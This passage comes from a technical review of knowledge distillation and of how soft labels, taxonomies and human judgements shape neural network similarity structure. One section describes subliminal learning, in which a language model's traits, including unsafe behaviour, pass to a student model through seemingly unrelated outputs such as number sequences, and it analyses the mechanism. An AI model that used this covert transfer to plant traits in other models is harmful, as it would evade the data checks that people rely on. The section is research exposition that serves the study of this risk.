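Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues, in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, also point to work on random teachers, by Sarnthein and others in 2023, as evidence that class similarities cannot explain all of the benefit. But their own experiments count against the idea that distillation is only label smoothing. They trained the teacher on the whole dataset and its students on a fraction of it, and repeated the comparison with smoothing for each fraction. The table gives the accuracy of students trained on one-hot labels, followed by the gains from smoothing and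 distillation in percentage points:

| Share of images | CIFAR-100, one-hot | Smoothing | Distillation | CIFAR-10, one-hot | Smoothing | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12.4 | +0.5 | +9.8 | 56.9 | −0.7 | +4.7 |
| 10% | 35.4 | +0.4 | +25.5 | 74.2 | −0.8 | +6.0 |
| 20% | 53.2 | +0.5 | +16.7 | 78.8 | −0.2 | +4.8 |
| 40% | 65.7 | +0.6 | +8.8 | 82.4 | −0.2 | +3.3 |
| 100% | 74.4 | +0.5 | +2.1 | 85.4 | +0.3 | +1.5 |

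When students were trained on a tenth of CIFAR-100, distillation raised accuracy from 35.4% to 60.8%, while smoothing had almost no effect. Lanzillotta and colleagues describe the two methods as similar on the full dataset, but on all of CIFAR-100 distillation raised accuracy by 2.1 points and smoothing by only 0.5. They used the smoothing settings of Yuan and colleagues, whose hand-made teacher had matched a real one. The two groups' results may differ because they used different pairs of teacher and student networks.

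The comparison was not quite even, because distilled students learned only from the teacher's probabilities, while the smoothed target made up just a tenth of the loss and the one-hot label made up the rest. A second test is therefore useful. When students learned only the class to which the teacher gave the highest probability, the gains shrank, especially with little data, so the probabilities of the other classes must have contributed.

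The teacher's outputs need not have contributed a fixed matrix of similarities between classes. The teacher was trained on ten times as many images as a student given a tenth of the data, and its probabilities for each image reflect all of that training. It might assign some probability to "otter" for one beaver image and to "seal" for another, a difference that a single row for "beaver" cannot capture. Researchers could separate class similarity from this image-specific information by training students on the teacher's average probabilities for each class. Lanzillotta and colleagues did not run this comparison, so their result shows that the teacher's outputs provide more than regularisation, but not how much of the rest is similarity between classes.

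### Similarities inside the student

Lanzillotta and colleagues also measured representations directly, by computing the CKA between the penultimate layers of the teacher and each student. On images, distilled students were closer to the teacher than students trained on labels were, especially when they had little data. Students with closer representations also tended to gain more accuracy. On small fractions of CIFAR-10, three distilled students with different random starts resembled each other much more than students trained on labels did.

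The students took over the teacher's pattern of similarities among images. Comparing individual units gave no consistent result, which is unsurprising for networks with different random starts.

It is not obvious why this should happen, because the student never sees the teacher's representations. Suppose it reproduces the teacher's logits exactly. With φ as the representation and W as the weights of the final layer, the dot products of the logits then agree for any two training images x and x′:

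φₛ(x)ᵀ WₛᵀWₛ φₛ(x′) = φₜ(x)ᵀ WₜᵀWₜ φₜ(x′)

The subscripts s and t stand for student and teacher. The dot products of the representations would also agree, up to a common factor, if both weight matrices were orthogonal, which is impossible when the number of classes differs from the number of units. But in the unconstrained features model, weight decay ensures that equal logits lead to equal similarities. Lanzillotta and colleagues also suggest neural collapse as a possible explanation, but leave it to future work.

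For language, by contrast, distilled students trained on a collection of books were often less similar to the teacher than students trained without a teacher, although distillation lowered their prediction error when data were scarce. Lanzillotta and colleagues suspect a different mechanism. The assumptions behind the geometric theory hold much less well here. The vocabulary had about 16,000 tokens, compared with 1,024 units in the student's last layer, and each batch of text appeared only once in training, so the loss was probably far from its minimum. The evidence that distillation transfers similarities is therefore limited to image classifiers.

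In a further test on images, the researchers froze the students' representations and fitted a new linear classifier to them with the full dataset. Distilled students kept their lead, so the benefit does not depend on the original final layer. A second test used a measure that combines the contributions of all layers, based on how the outputs respond to changes in the weights. By this measure, alignment was also higher after distillation, but the values were generally lower than for the last hidden layer alone, which suggests that the effect is strongest near the output.

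Kang and Kim (2026), in *What Do Students Learn?*, looked at individual features. They trained 20 ResNet-18 students, 20 ResNet-152 teachers and 20 undistilled ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100. From each network's penultimate layer they extracted the 50 directions along which its representations varied most. They grouped directions that responded alike across networks into common features and recorded which features were active for which images:

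| Networks | Features in common |
|---|---|
| student and teacher | 170 |
| student and undistilled network | 132 |
| undistilled network and teacher | 96 |

The students shared more features with their much larger teachers than with undistilled networks of their own architecture. They also used about 60 features per image, close to the teachers' 59, while the undistilled networks used 71. Kang and Kim conclude that distillation removes features that apply to few images and leaves a smaller set that the student reuses more often.

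The students' counts per image may also be lower because the 20 students agree more with each other. A feature counts as active if any of the 20 networks of that type uses it, so the count can exceed the 50 directions of a single network. More agreement would therefore lower the students' total even if each student used as many features as before. Lanzillotta and colleagues found this kind of agreement among distilled students. The overlap of 170 features is harder to explain this way. But without comparison students trained with smoothed labels or a shuffled teacher, it is unclear whether the teacher's similarities caused the overlap or whether any good regulariser would produce features like these.

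### Imperfect imitation

A student can have representations similar to its teacher's and still often disagree with it. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) distilled a ResNet-20 into another ResNet-20 on CIFAR-100. The student gave the same top answer as the teacher on only 77% of test images, but the CKA between them was 0.94, 0.93 and 0.89 in the network's three stages. The experiment did not include a student trained on labels, so these scores do not show how much of the similarity came from distillation.

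Limited capacity cannot explain the disagreement, since the student could have reached the teacher's exact weights. The student and teacher also disagreed on the training images, where agreement was 79% after 300 epochs and 83% after 5,000. Stanton and colleagues then started students from mixtures of random weights and the teacher's final weights. Students that started with up to 25% of the teacher's weights settled on a worse solution, while those that started with 37.5% or more reached nearly 100% agreement. The researchers conclude that a matching solution exists but the optimiser fails to find it.

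Better imitation did not always make students more accurate. When teacher and student were single networks of the same kind, adding artificial images to the training set increased the student's agreement with the teacher but lowered its accuracy, which had been higher than the teacher's. When the teacher was an ensemble of three networks, agreement and accuracy rose together. Lanzillotta and colleagues found that, across different dataset sizes, students that agreed more with the teacher gained more from distillation.

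A student's agreement with a teacher is also weak evidence that the student learned from that teacher. As a control, Stanton and colleagues distilled students from a different, independently trained teacher. These students often agreed with the first teacher nearly as much as its own students did.

### How much comes from the data

Independently trained networks might agree on which classes are similar because they all have trouble telling the same images apart. *Exploring Dark Knowledge under Various Teacher Capacities and Addressing Capacity Mismatch* (2024) compares small and large teachers on five image datasets. Large teachers spread probability more evenly over the wrong classes, but the wrong classes with the highest probabilities are mostly the same for both. The comparison uses one randomly chosen image per dataset, so it is only an illustration.

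Kang and Kim tested the idea on all 100 classes of CIFAR-100. They averaged the teacher's probabilities over the test images of each class and compared them with the share of those images that an undistilled ResNet-18 assigned to each wrong class. The correlation between the two was about 0.85. The amounts matched less well, with an average overlap of 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. A network without a teacher therefore makes roughly the mistakes that a teacher's wrong-class probabilities would predict. Both sets of numbers come from the same test images, which may raise the correlation somewhat, but much of the structure in dark knowledge evidently comes from the photographs. A student that represents otters and beavers as similar might therefore have done so without the teacher.

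Kang and Kim then used a network's own confusions as soft labels, alternating this with ordinary training. After 300 epochs, accuracy was 77.1% for ResNet-18 and 79.4% for ResNet-50, compared with 75.9% and 78.5% after 200 epochs of ordinary training. They did not compare the method with uniform smoothing, so the gain may again be due to regularisation. When the network trained on its confusions for too long, accuracy dropped sharply, to 66.3% in one run. Kang and Kim attribute this to the training reinforcing accidental confusions, such as birds with cars.

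Developers can train a student directly to reproduce the teacher's similarities. Fang and colleagues describe relational distillation, which adds a loss that penalises differences between the teacher's and the student's distances for the same pairs of inputs. The student need not have the same architecture or number of units. Matching the activations themselves is stricter and not always useful. When Furlanello and colleagues added a penalty on the distance between the student's and the teacher's activations, the students did slightly worse than with ordinary distillation.

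### Traits transmitted through unrelated outputs

A teacher's outputs can also carry information unrelated to similarities between the answers it scores. In the best-known demonstration, Cloud and colleagues (*Nature*, April 2026) instructed a language model to prefer owls and then had it generate sequences of integers. A second model, fine-tuned on these sequences without seeing the instruction, also came to prefer owls. Cloud and colleagues call this subliminal learning. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) note in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* that the same procedure can transfer unsafe behaviour, which makes it a safety problem.

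A version with handwritten digits shows the mechanism in a network small enough to analyse. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) use a network with thirteen logits, ten for the digits and three that stand for nothing. They train the teacher on digits, using only the ten digit logits. The student starts from the same initial weights and learns to match the teacher's other three logits on images of random noise, without seeing any digits or labels. Over 100 runs, it still classified 55% of test digits correctly on average, compared with about 10% by chance. Individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%.

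The teacher's meaningless logits change during its training because they depend on the same hidden layers as the digits. Let Δ be the total change in the teacher's weights. If it is small, the three logits for a given input change by about JΔ, where J contains their derivatives with respect to the weights. A student that starts from the same weights and reduces the squared difference between its three logits and the teacher's takes a first step of ηJᵀJΔ, with η as the learning rate. The dot product of this step with Δ is

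Δᵀ(ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²

This is never negative, so the student moves partly in the teacher's direction, whatever the input shows. Near the starting point, moving the weights in the direction that improved the teacher's digit recognition also improves the student's. If the student starts from different weights, its derivatives differ from the teacher's and the guarantee no longer holds.

This argument and the theory of Cloud and colleagues cover only the first step, so Kitkana and Arora measured what happens afterwards. At each step they compared the student's gradient with the gradient that would have improved its digit recognition. The two had a positive dot product on 78% of steps, but their average cosine was only 0.0075, so they were almost perpendicular on average. Removing the shared component from the updates whenever it was positive reduced accuracy to 10%, although the student learned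 the three meaningless logits as well as before. A milder intervention, which kept the student's outputs close to their starting values early in training, reduced accuracy only to 49%.

In this experiment, the student can classify digits only because its hidden layers have changed. The loss contains only the three meaningless logits, so the weights that produce the ten digit logits receive no gradient and keep their random initial values. Training on one set of outputs can therefore alter features that a quite different task depends on, at least when student and teacher share their initial weights.

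Starting the student from the teacher's initial weights made little difference in ordinary distillation. When Stanton and colleagues tried it, CKA in the last stage rose from 0.885 to 0.890, and agreement stayed at 77%. This may be because any student can learn about the task from class probabilities for real photographs. The meaningless logits are informative only for a network that responds to changes in its weights as the teacher does.

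In language models too, the signal from each example is weak but accumulates over training. Liu and colleagues compute how much higher each number sequence's log-probability is under the owl instruction than under neutral ones. Averaged over the teacher's own sequences, this gap is a KL divergence, so it is positive whenever the instruction changes the teacher's output distribution at all. In a single training step, a sequence's gap correlated only weakly with how far it moved the student toward the trait (0.05 to 0.27). But when they grouped sequences by gap and trained a student on each group for 200 steps, the correlation between a group's average gap and the student's total shift was 0.77 to 0.85.

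Transfer between different language models was substantially weaker than within one model. It is apparently still possible, since Liu and colleagues cite a study that found transfer between model families through filtered records of agents' actions. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) reports that Behrens and Zdeborová (2026) showed that distillation can also pass on information about examples that the teacher had memorised and the student never saw.

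### Near-misses among traits

Similarity returns when the trait itself has close neighbours. Zhao and Zhong gave teachers a preference for one of 30 colours, animals or cities, trained students on unrelated outputs such as numbers or program code, and measured how the student's probability of naming each of the 30 changed. The results form a matrix with one row for each teacher's trait and one column for each possible answer:

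SL(z, z′) = average of log [ p_after(z′ | question) / p_before(z′ | question) ]

The average covers ten questions, such as "What's your favorite color?" An entry of 0.7 means that the probability of answer z′ roughly doubled after training on outputs from a teacher that preferred z.

Students took over more than the teacher's own trait. In 75.3% of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than that trait, so the largest entry lay off the diagonal. In 56.4%, an answer from the same group gained more than the trait, for instance another shade of the same hue. In the most extreme example, the student of the vermilion teacher gave "red" a log-probability 10.89 higher than a control student did. The difference was 6.21 for "scarlet" and only 0.16 for "vermilion" itself.

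Zhao and Zhong found more transfer within groups than between them in all 30 combinations of model, output type and trait category they tested, after correcting for traits that transfer strongly and answers that rise in general. The strength of the effect varied widely. The pattern of transfer between groups was also similar across five language models, with median correlations of 0.72 for cities, 0.59 for colours and 0.46 for animals.

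No grader had treated emerald as close to green, so the models' own representations are a likely source of this closeness. For each teacher, Zhao and Zhong recorded how the instruction changed the model's internal activations just before it began to produce numbers. They added a scaled-down version of this change to an untrained student while it answered the questions. Across twelve settings, the resulting shifts in its answers had correlations of 0.35 to 0.81 with the transfer matrix. Comparing only how two instructions changed the probabilities of the numbers gave correlations of 0.28 to 0.72.

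The matrix also went from broad effects to specific ones. Early in training, nearly every colour teacher made "blue", the model's usual favourite, less likely in its student and most other colours more likely. Differences between teachers emerged later. For the vermilion teacher, the four reds in the comparison had gained about equally by step 50, and "red" and "scarlet" pulled ahead only after that. Zhao and Zhong connect this to the staged learning that Saxe and colleagues described. All their students started from the same checkpoint as their teachers, so it is still unknown whether the pattern would hold if the teacher and student were different models.

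## Similarities supplied by taxonomies and human judgements

A teacher's similarities come largely from the same kind of photographs that the student sees, so their effect is hard to isolate. Experimenters can instead choose the similarities, such as those in a biological taxonomy, then train one network with them and a second network on the same images with the similarities scrambled.

### Soft labels from a class tree

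Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues (2019) found in *Making Better Mistakes* that as ImageNet classifiers came to make fewer mistakes, the remaining mistakes stayed about as severe. They measured a mistake's severity as the height, in a tree of classes, of the lowest category that contains both the predicted and the correct class. If the tree groups otters and beavers as mammals, mistaking an otter for a beaver is less severe than mistaking it for a truck, because only a very general category contains both otters and trucks.

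To make mistakes milder, they derived soft labels from the tree. The distance d between two classes is the height of their lowest common category divided by the height of the whole tree. For an image of class C, the target probability of class A is

y(A) = exp(−β d(A, C)) / Σ_B exp(−β d(B, C))

This is the target that a reward of −d would produce with a uniform reference policy. Here β is the reciprocal of the KL penalty, so a larger β gives a sharper target. In a tree that first separates animals from vehicles, the beaver is at distance 0.5 from the otter and 1 from the car and the truck. At β = 4, the beaver's soft label assigns 0.853 to the beaver, 0.115 to the otter, and 0.016 each to the car and the truck, the same label that half credit for the partner produced at a KL penalty of 0.25. For a balanced tree, the unconstrained features model predicts a squared distance of 2βd between two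 class means, so the penultimate layer would reproduce the tree.

Bertinetto and colleagues started from a ResNet-18 with ImageNet weights and trained it further on two datasets. The first, tieredImageNet-H, has 608 ImageNet classes in a tree of height 13, taken from WordNet, a database that organises English nouns by meaning. The other, iNaturalist-19, has 1,010 classes of organisms in a biological taxonomy with eight levels. In the table, top-1 error is the percentage of test images for which the most probable class is wrong. The other columns give average heights in the tree, and a correct answer counts as zero:

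| Dataset and target | Top-1 error | Height, errors only | Height, all images | Height, top 20 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tieredImageNet-H, one-hot | 31.6 | 6.97 | 2.20 | 7.05 |
| tieredImageNet-H, β = 30 | 31.7 | 6.98 | 2.21 | 7.04 |
| tieredImageNet-H, β = 5 | 37.3 | 6.62 | 2.47 | 6.26 |
| iNaturalist-19, one-hot | 44.0 | 2.43 | 1.07 | 2.87 |
| iNaturalist-19, β = 30 | 44.0 | 2.35 | 1.03 | 2.29 |
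| iNaturalist-19, β = 10 | 55.5 | 2.10 | 1.16 | 1.99 |

Strong softening made the average mistake milder but also made mistakes more frequent. The targets help explain this. At β = 5, even the most distant class gets e⁻⁵, or 0.7%, of the correct class's probability. With 607 wrong classes, these amounts add up, so the correct class has a target probability below 0.2.

### Milder mistakes or more of them

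A network can lower the average severity of its mistakes without improving any prediction, by adding mild mistakes. Karthik, Prabhu and colleagues (2021) argued in *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes* that this is mostly what happens. They retrained the same kinds of models and counted the mistakes at each height in the taxonomy. As β decreased, the number of mild mistakes grew, while the number of severe ones stayed about the same.

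The figures for tieredImageNet-H fit this account. Out of 1,000 test images, the one-hot network gets 316 wrong at an average height of 6.97, and the network with β = 5 gets 373 wrong at an average height of 6.62. If the original 316 mistakes had stayed the same, adding 57 mistakes with an average height of 4.7 would produce the whole decline in average height.

Karthik and colleagues therefore preferred the average over all images, and by that measure one-hot training was close to the best method. The small advantage of β = 30 on iNaturalist-19 also disappeared in their runs. They cropped the images differently, which made every model more accurate, and the average height over all images was 0.98 for the soft labels and 0.96 for one-hot training.

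Soft labels also made the networks' confidence unreliable. At β = 5 on tieredImageNet-H, confidence and accuracy differed by 59 percentage points on average, compared with 1.6 points for one-hot labels. Much of this gap comes from the targets, which give the correct class a probability below 0.2. A network that matches them is underconfident if it is right most of the time. Dividing the logits by a fitted temperature reduced the gap only to 10.9 points.

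One improvement did survive the criticism. Soft labels moved related classes up the network's ranking, as the last column of the table shows. But Karthik and colleagues obtained an even better ranking from a network trained on one-hot labels, without retraining it. For each class k they computed the expected severity of answering k,

R(k) = Σⱼ C(k, j) p(j)

where C(k, j) is the height of the lowest category containing k and j, and p(j) is the network's probability for j. They then ranked the classes from lowest to highest expected severity. If a network gives 0.40 to car, 0.35 to beaver and 0.25 to otter, the expected severities are 1.20, 1.05 and 1.15, so the answer changes from car to beaver. Karthik and colleagues prove that the answer never changes when one class has more than half the probability, so accuracy hardly suffers.

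Garg, Sani and Anand (2022), in *Learning Hierarchy Aware Features for Reducing Mistake Severity*, repeated the comparison on tieredImageNet-H. The correction lowered the average height of the top 20 classes from 7.17 to 6.11 and left the error at about 30.6%. Soft labels with β = 4 gave an average height of 6.21 and an error of 39.0%. The correction adjusts the final probabilities without changing any representation, so a ranking that follows the tree is not evidence that the network's internal distances also follow it.

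### Classifiers at every level of the tree

Garg and colleagues accept that earlier methods made mistakes milder at the expense of accuracy, but argue that better features can avoid this tradeoff. Their network has a separate classifier for each level of the tree, all using the same features. Only the finest-level classifier learns from the labels. Each coarser classifier learns to agree with the one below it, so its probability for "animal" should equal the sum of the lower classifier's probabilities for "beaver" and "otter".

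Two further loss terms shape the geometry more directly. The first pushes the coarse predictions for images from different categories apart. The second turns the weight vector of each category toward the sum of its subclasses' weight vectors. The table compares the method with one-hot training and with the test-time correction, averaged over three random seeds. Severity is the average height of the mistakes only:

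| Dataset | Error, one-hot | Error, tree-shaped features | Severity, one-hot | Severity, tree-shaped features | Severity, one-hot with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 22.3 | 22.3 | 2.35 | 2.24 | 2.31 |
| iNaturalist-19 | 36.4 | 36.4 | 2.39 | 2.28 | 2.33 |
| tieredImageNet-H | 30.6 | 30.5 | 7.05 | 7.03 | 6.99 |

On CIFAR-100 and iNaturalist-19, mistakes became about 5% milder on average without becoming more frequent, so the gain can't have come from adding mild mistakes. On tieredImageNet-H there was almost no gain, and the simple correction helped slightly more.

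Garg and colleagues also added the loss terms one at a time. On CIFAR-100, making the classifiers agree lowered the severity only from 2.37 to 2.36, and adding the term for the weight vectors lowered it to 2.24. On iNaturalist-19, the same two steps lowered it from 2.39 to 2.34 and then to 2.31. At least on CIFAR-100, the improvement came mostly from a loss that acts directly on the geometry rather than from a grader that only scores answers.

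### Scrambled trees

In the unconstrained features model, a grader that pairs beavers with trucks works as well as one that pairs them with otters. Bertinetto and colleagues tested a version of this on real networks by repeating their experiments with randomised trees, measuring the severity of mistakes on the same random tree used for training. On both datasets, the networks learned the random trees far less well than the real ones.

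A network that misidentifies a photograph of an otter usually confuses it with a similar-looking animal. A random tree scatters those animals over distant branches, so it counts this ordinary mistake as severe. To do well on the random tree, the network would have to confuse otters with whatever classes happened to be placed near them, such as trucks.

Karthik and colleagues ran a similar test, in which they kept the shape of the tree but shuffled the classes among its leaves. Networks trained with the shuffled tree matched its ranking of classes much less well than the test-time correction did. The correction can follow any tree because it needs only a confident prediction and a table of heights. The desired ranking was therefore attainable, but it was hard to get a network to learn it from photographs.

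More surprisingly, the random tree gave a lower top-1 error than the real one in several settings. Bertinetto and colleagues speculate that a tree based on visual similarity keeps a network from learning correlations that lower the error but generalise poorly. The soft-label formula suggests a simpler reason. A real tree gives extra probability to classes that look alike, which narrows the gap between the logits that the network has most trouble separating. A random tree mostly narrows gaps between classes that are easy to tell apart in photographs, such as otter and truck.

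The same reasoning applies to their second method, hierarchical cross-entropy, where they also found lower errors with random trees. This loss keeps the one-hot label but splits the prediction into steps. The probability of beaver is the probability of animal times the probability of beaver given animal, so the usual loss is −log p(animal) − log p(beaver given animal). Hierarchical cross-entropy gives the finer steps less weight. With the real tree, this weakens the penalty for confusing beavers with otters. A random tree usually puts the two animals on different branches, so the loss still strongly penalizes confusing them.

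### When scrambling removes the benefit

Lucena (2022), in *Loss Functions for Classification using Structured Entropy*, obtained a different result with a closely related loss. Structured cross-entropy groups the classes in several ways, computes the usual loss for each grouping and averages the results. With equal weight on the four single classes and on the grouping into animals and vehicles, the loss for a beaver is

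−½ log p(beaver) − ½ log p(animal)

A network that gives 0.6 to beaver, 0.3 to otter and 0.05 to each vehicle has a loss of 0.31. If otter and truck swap probabilities, the loss rises to 0.47, whereas the one-hot loss is 0.51 in both cases. Otter therefore counts as a near-miss during training, but the loss is still lowest when beaver has all the probability.

On CIFAR-100, Lucena gave equal weight to the 100 classes, their 20 superclasses, 8 broader categories and 4 very broad ones. For a small network trained from scratch on 5,000 images, this raised accuracy from 29.9% to 30.8% on classes and from 43.4% to 45.8% on superclasses. With all 50,000 images, class accuracy stayed at 43.7%, but superclass accuracy rose from 58.4% to 59.5%.

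Lucena then shuffled the classes among the groups, keeping the number and sizes of the groups the same, and trained on the sets of 5,000 images again. The shuffled groups performed worse, so the gain depended on sensible groups and not on the shape of the loss. Similarly, Furlanello and colleagues lost more than half of the benefit when they shuffled a teacher's probabilities for the wrong classes.

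This finding is harder to reconcile with Bertinetto and colleagues' results on random trees. When the groups form a tree, structured cross-entropy is hierarchical cross-entropy with a particular set of weights. The example above can be rewritten as −log p(animal) − ½ log p(beaver given animal). Yet scrambling hurt performance in one experiment and sometimes lowered the error in the other.

The amount of earlier training may explain the difference. Lucena's network had to learn what animals look like from 50 pictures per class, and a sensible grouping let it pool the pictures of related classes. The networks of Bertinetto and colleagues already had features from ImageNet, so they had less to gain from pooling, and the main effect may have been weaker pressure to learn fine distinctions. Lucena's results also suggest this, since the gains in class accuracy nearly vanished with more data. However,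 a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet still improved slightly, from 80.3% to 80.8%.

Closeness can also be defined without a tree. Lucena also predicted the month from Californian weather records, using overlapping groups of three consecutive months that wrap around from December to January. This circular grouping gave better predictions than the ordinary loss at every weight he tried. Here he used gradient-boosted decision trees, which have no hidden layers to rearrange.

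### Random families of instruments

Flores Garcia, Aguilar and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Hierarchical Structures for Few-Shot Musical Instrument Recognition*, trained a network that turns one-second recordings into vectors and assigns each new recording to the instrument whose average vector is nearest. During training, the network also had to recognise the instrument's family, represented by the average of the vectors of its instruments. The families came from the Hornbostel-Sachs system, which classifies instruments by how they produce sound. The researchers also trained on ten scrambled trees, because chance can make a single one look better or worse than scrambling in general.

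The test used instruments that were absent from the training data, and the network received only a few examples of each. The best model, which used only the broadest instrument families, raised the average F1 score, a measure that balances missed and false identifications, from 0.779 to 0.811. The score for the zhongruan, a Chinese plucked string instrument, improved by about 17%. A guitar and a zhongruan produce sound in the same way, so features that string instruments share can help the network recognize a new one.

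The best of the ten random trees matched the real tree's F1 score, though with a larger spread between test episodes, and the worst did significantly worse than a network trained without any tree. Even the best one led to much more severe mistakes, measured against its own tree. The model could hardly have avoided this with unfamiliar instruments, because it can't tell from the sound of a zhongruan which random family the instrument belongs to. The F1 score is more informative, because it shows that a model can classify well after training on families that make no sense, although picking the best of ten favours the random trees.

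### Unrelated classes under one label

Graders impose closeness most strongly when they give two kinds of image the same label. Yang and colleagues had found that a network still separates CIFAR-10 classes that have been merged under one label. In *Probing clustering in neural network representations*, Nguyen and Kornblith (2023) asked whether it matters how closely related the merged classes are.

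They trained networks on 13 ImageNet superclasses, each with four subclasses, using only the superclass labels. They then clustered the representations within each superclass and measured how well the clusters matched the hidden subclasses. In a second version, they assigned the subclasses to superclasses at random, so that one label might cover a dog, a boat, a coat and a mushroom.

The subclasses formed much clearer clusters in the shuffled version, in both a ResNet-50 and the older VGG-16. The difference tended to be largest near the end of the network, where the labels should have the most influence. The way images grouped together was also more consistent across training runs. Nguyen and Kornblith suggest that when subclasses share few visual features, the simplest strategy is to learn separate features for each and combine them only to produce the label.

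Some of the difference would exist in any network, because it is easier to tell dogs from boats than one kind of dog from another. Clustering the shuffled groups in a network trained on the natural labels would show how much of the difference this explains. Whatever that comparison shows, the network still represented a dog and a boat as clearly different things even though they had the same label.

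Together with the random trees, this suggests that photographs limit the similarities a grader can impose. An arbitrary similarity still changes accuracy and can make a classifier worse, but networks follow it less closely than one that agrees with the images. Most of these experiments measured predictions. Nguyen and Kornblith looked at representations, but they measured how distinct the subclasses within a label were, not how far the labels had pulled them together.

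Nguyen and Kornblith also tested whether the results carried over to other data, using networks trained on either superclass or subclass labels to cluster images of flowers, pets, cars and land use seen from the air. The subclass labels helped only a little, except on pets, where many of the breeds were themselves subclasses in the training data. The fineness of the grader's distinctions therefore mattered mostly for images similar to those it had graded.

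### Disagreement between annotators

People can also supply similarities, most simply by disagreeing about a label. The CIFAR-10H labels record how often human annotators chose each class for a picture from CIFAR-10. These labels can vary between pictures of the same class, whereas a taxonomy gives every cat the same soft label. A blurred cat might be labelled 70% cat and 30% dog, and a sharp one 100% cat. Bertinetto and colleagues note that Peterson and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers on such labels and found strong generalisation. Bertinetto and colleagues add that their own soft labels can be understood in a similar way, as a model of the doubt a person would feel between closely related classes.

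Disagreement measures how easily people confuse two things, which is only part of how similar they find them. Nobody mistakes the cat in a sharp photograph for a dog, so the photograph's label is one-hot, even though most people would say a cat is more like a dog than like a truck. To measure this kind of similarity, researchers have to ask people about it directly.

### Choosing the odd one out

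One common method shows people three pictures and asks which is the odd one out. The other two count as the most similar pair. Hebart and colleagues (2020) collected 1.46 million such choices from 5,301 people for THINGS, a collection of 1,854 everyday objects. People do not always agree, so even a perfect predictor could match only about 67% of the choices, compared with 33% for guessing.

Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, gave neural networks the same task. They computed the cosine similarity between each pair of representations and counted the picture outside the most similar pair as the network's choice. Across a large set of models, agreement with people was almost unrelated to ImageNet accuracy (correlation of 0.099).

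A second set of triplets used the superclasses of CIFAR-100 in place of human answers, with two pictures from one superclass and a third from another. Models' scores on these triplets were closely related to their accuracy on ImageNet. Better classifiers thus recovered more of the taxonomy without coming closer to human judgements of similarity, so a grader based on the taxonomy cannot simply replace one based on human judgements, or vice versa.

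Versions of ResNet-50 trained with different losses varied substantially in how closely they matched human similarity judgements, while different architectures trained with the same loss matched them about equally well. Models trained on image-text pairs or on larger and more varied datasets did better than those trained on ImageNet alone. They represented concepts such as food and animals well, but were weaker on objects related to sports or royalty.

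### Fitting a network to human choices

Human choices can also serve as a training signal. Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023), in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, took finished networks and replaced each representation x with Wx + b. They chose the matrix W and the vector b to make the human choices as probable as possible, where the probability that people pair images i and j out of i, j and k is

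exp(Sᵢⱼ) / (exp(Sᵢⱼ) + exp(Sᵢₖ) + exp(Sⱼₖ))

and S is the dot product of two transformed representations. Here people grade the distances themselves, and no answer probabilities stand in between.

A transform fitted only to these choices, with a general penalty on large weights, destroyed much of the detail in the representations. The triplets consist of randomly chosen objects, so the choices mostly reflect broad categories, and the fitting did not reward preserving finer distinctions. In the larger of two versions of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, only 12% of ImageNet pictures kept the same nearest neighbour after the transform.

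Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore developed a second transform, which they call gLocal. Two extra loss terms keep W close to a uniform rescaling and preserve the similarities between neighbouring ImageNet pictures. With it, 76% of pictures kept their nearest neighbour. The table gives results for the larger CLIP model:

| Measure | Original | Human choices only | gLocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human choices (%) | 46.71 | 60.13 | 60.05 |
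| Accuracy with five examples per class (%) | 67.71 | 47.62 | 69.91 |
| Anomaly detection (100 = perfect) | 90.16 | 92.79 | 95.19 |

Both transforms match human similarity judgements equally well, but only gLocal improves classification from five examples, while the other transform worsens it by 20 points. Matching a grader's similarities more closely is therefore not always better, because a transform can reach the same broad agreement whether it keeps or loses the fine distinctions that a later task needs.

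The gains were largest where the new task used broad categories. With five examples per class, accuracy rose from 65.3% to 71.9% on a task with 13 such categories, but only from 72.2% to 73.0% on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. The broad task required the model to recognise, for example, an unfamiliar garment after seeing a few others, which is easier in a space that groups all garments together. For networks trained only on ImageNet, the transform brought no consistent improvement. Muttenthaler and colleagues suspect that those networks may not represent the concepts people use to organise objects.

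To check that people's choices mattered, they refitted the transform to triplets in which the odd one out was always an object that people had not chosen. Depending on the settings, the transform either left the representations unchanged, with no effect on later tasks, or changed them and made performance substantially worse. This control is harsher than shuffling the choices, because the false choices contradict people every time. The result shows that not every rearrangement of this kind helps, but it does not show how random choices would affect performance.

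These experiments change distances without teaching the network anything new about images, because a linear transform can only reweight and mix the features already in the last layer. With plenty of training data, a new linear classifier could undo any invertible transform. Five examples per class are too few for that, so the geometry determines which unseen images the classifier treats as alike.

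The group's later method, AligNet (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025), goes further by fine-tuning vision models toward human similarity judgements. Researchers have since used three of the resulting models to test whether any fixed set of similarities can match human judgements.

### Similarity that changes with context

In 1977 the psychologist Amos Tversky objected to treating similarity as a distance. People can judge A to be more similar to B than B is to A, and their judgements depend on which other items are present, whereas a distance is the same in both directions and doesn't depend on context.

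If "dog" earns credit for a poodle but "poodle" earns none for other dogs, a classifier can reproduce this asymmetry in its logits, because the logit for "dog" on a picture of a poodle combines the "dog" template with the poodle's representation. The distance between the two class means is the same in both directions, so comparing it with the grader's matrix loses the direction of the credit.

For context, psychologists have a remedy that keeps the geometry. Nosofsky showed in 1986 that distances can describe human judgements very well if each context gives its own weights to the dimensions. Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, published in April 2026, apply this idea to neural networks. Their model computes the similarity of images i and j in the context of a third image c as

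s(i, j | c) = xᵢᵀ A_c xⱼ

where xᵢ and xⱼ are transformed representations and a small network computes the matrix A_c from the context image. In one of their examples, the three pictures show a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. A model with fixed similarities groups the two vehicles and rejects the dog. When the context is a picture of a deer, people reject the canoe, because the other two pictures contain animals, and so does the context-sensitive model.

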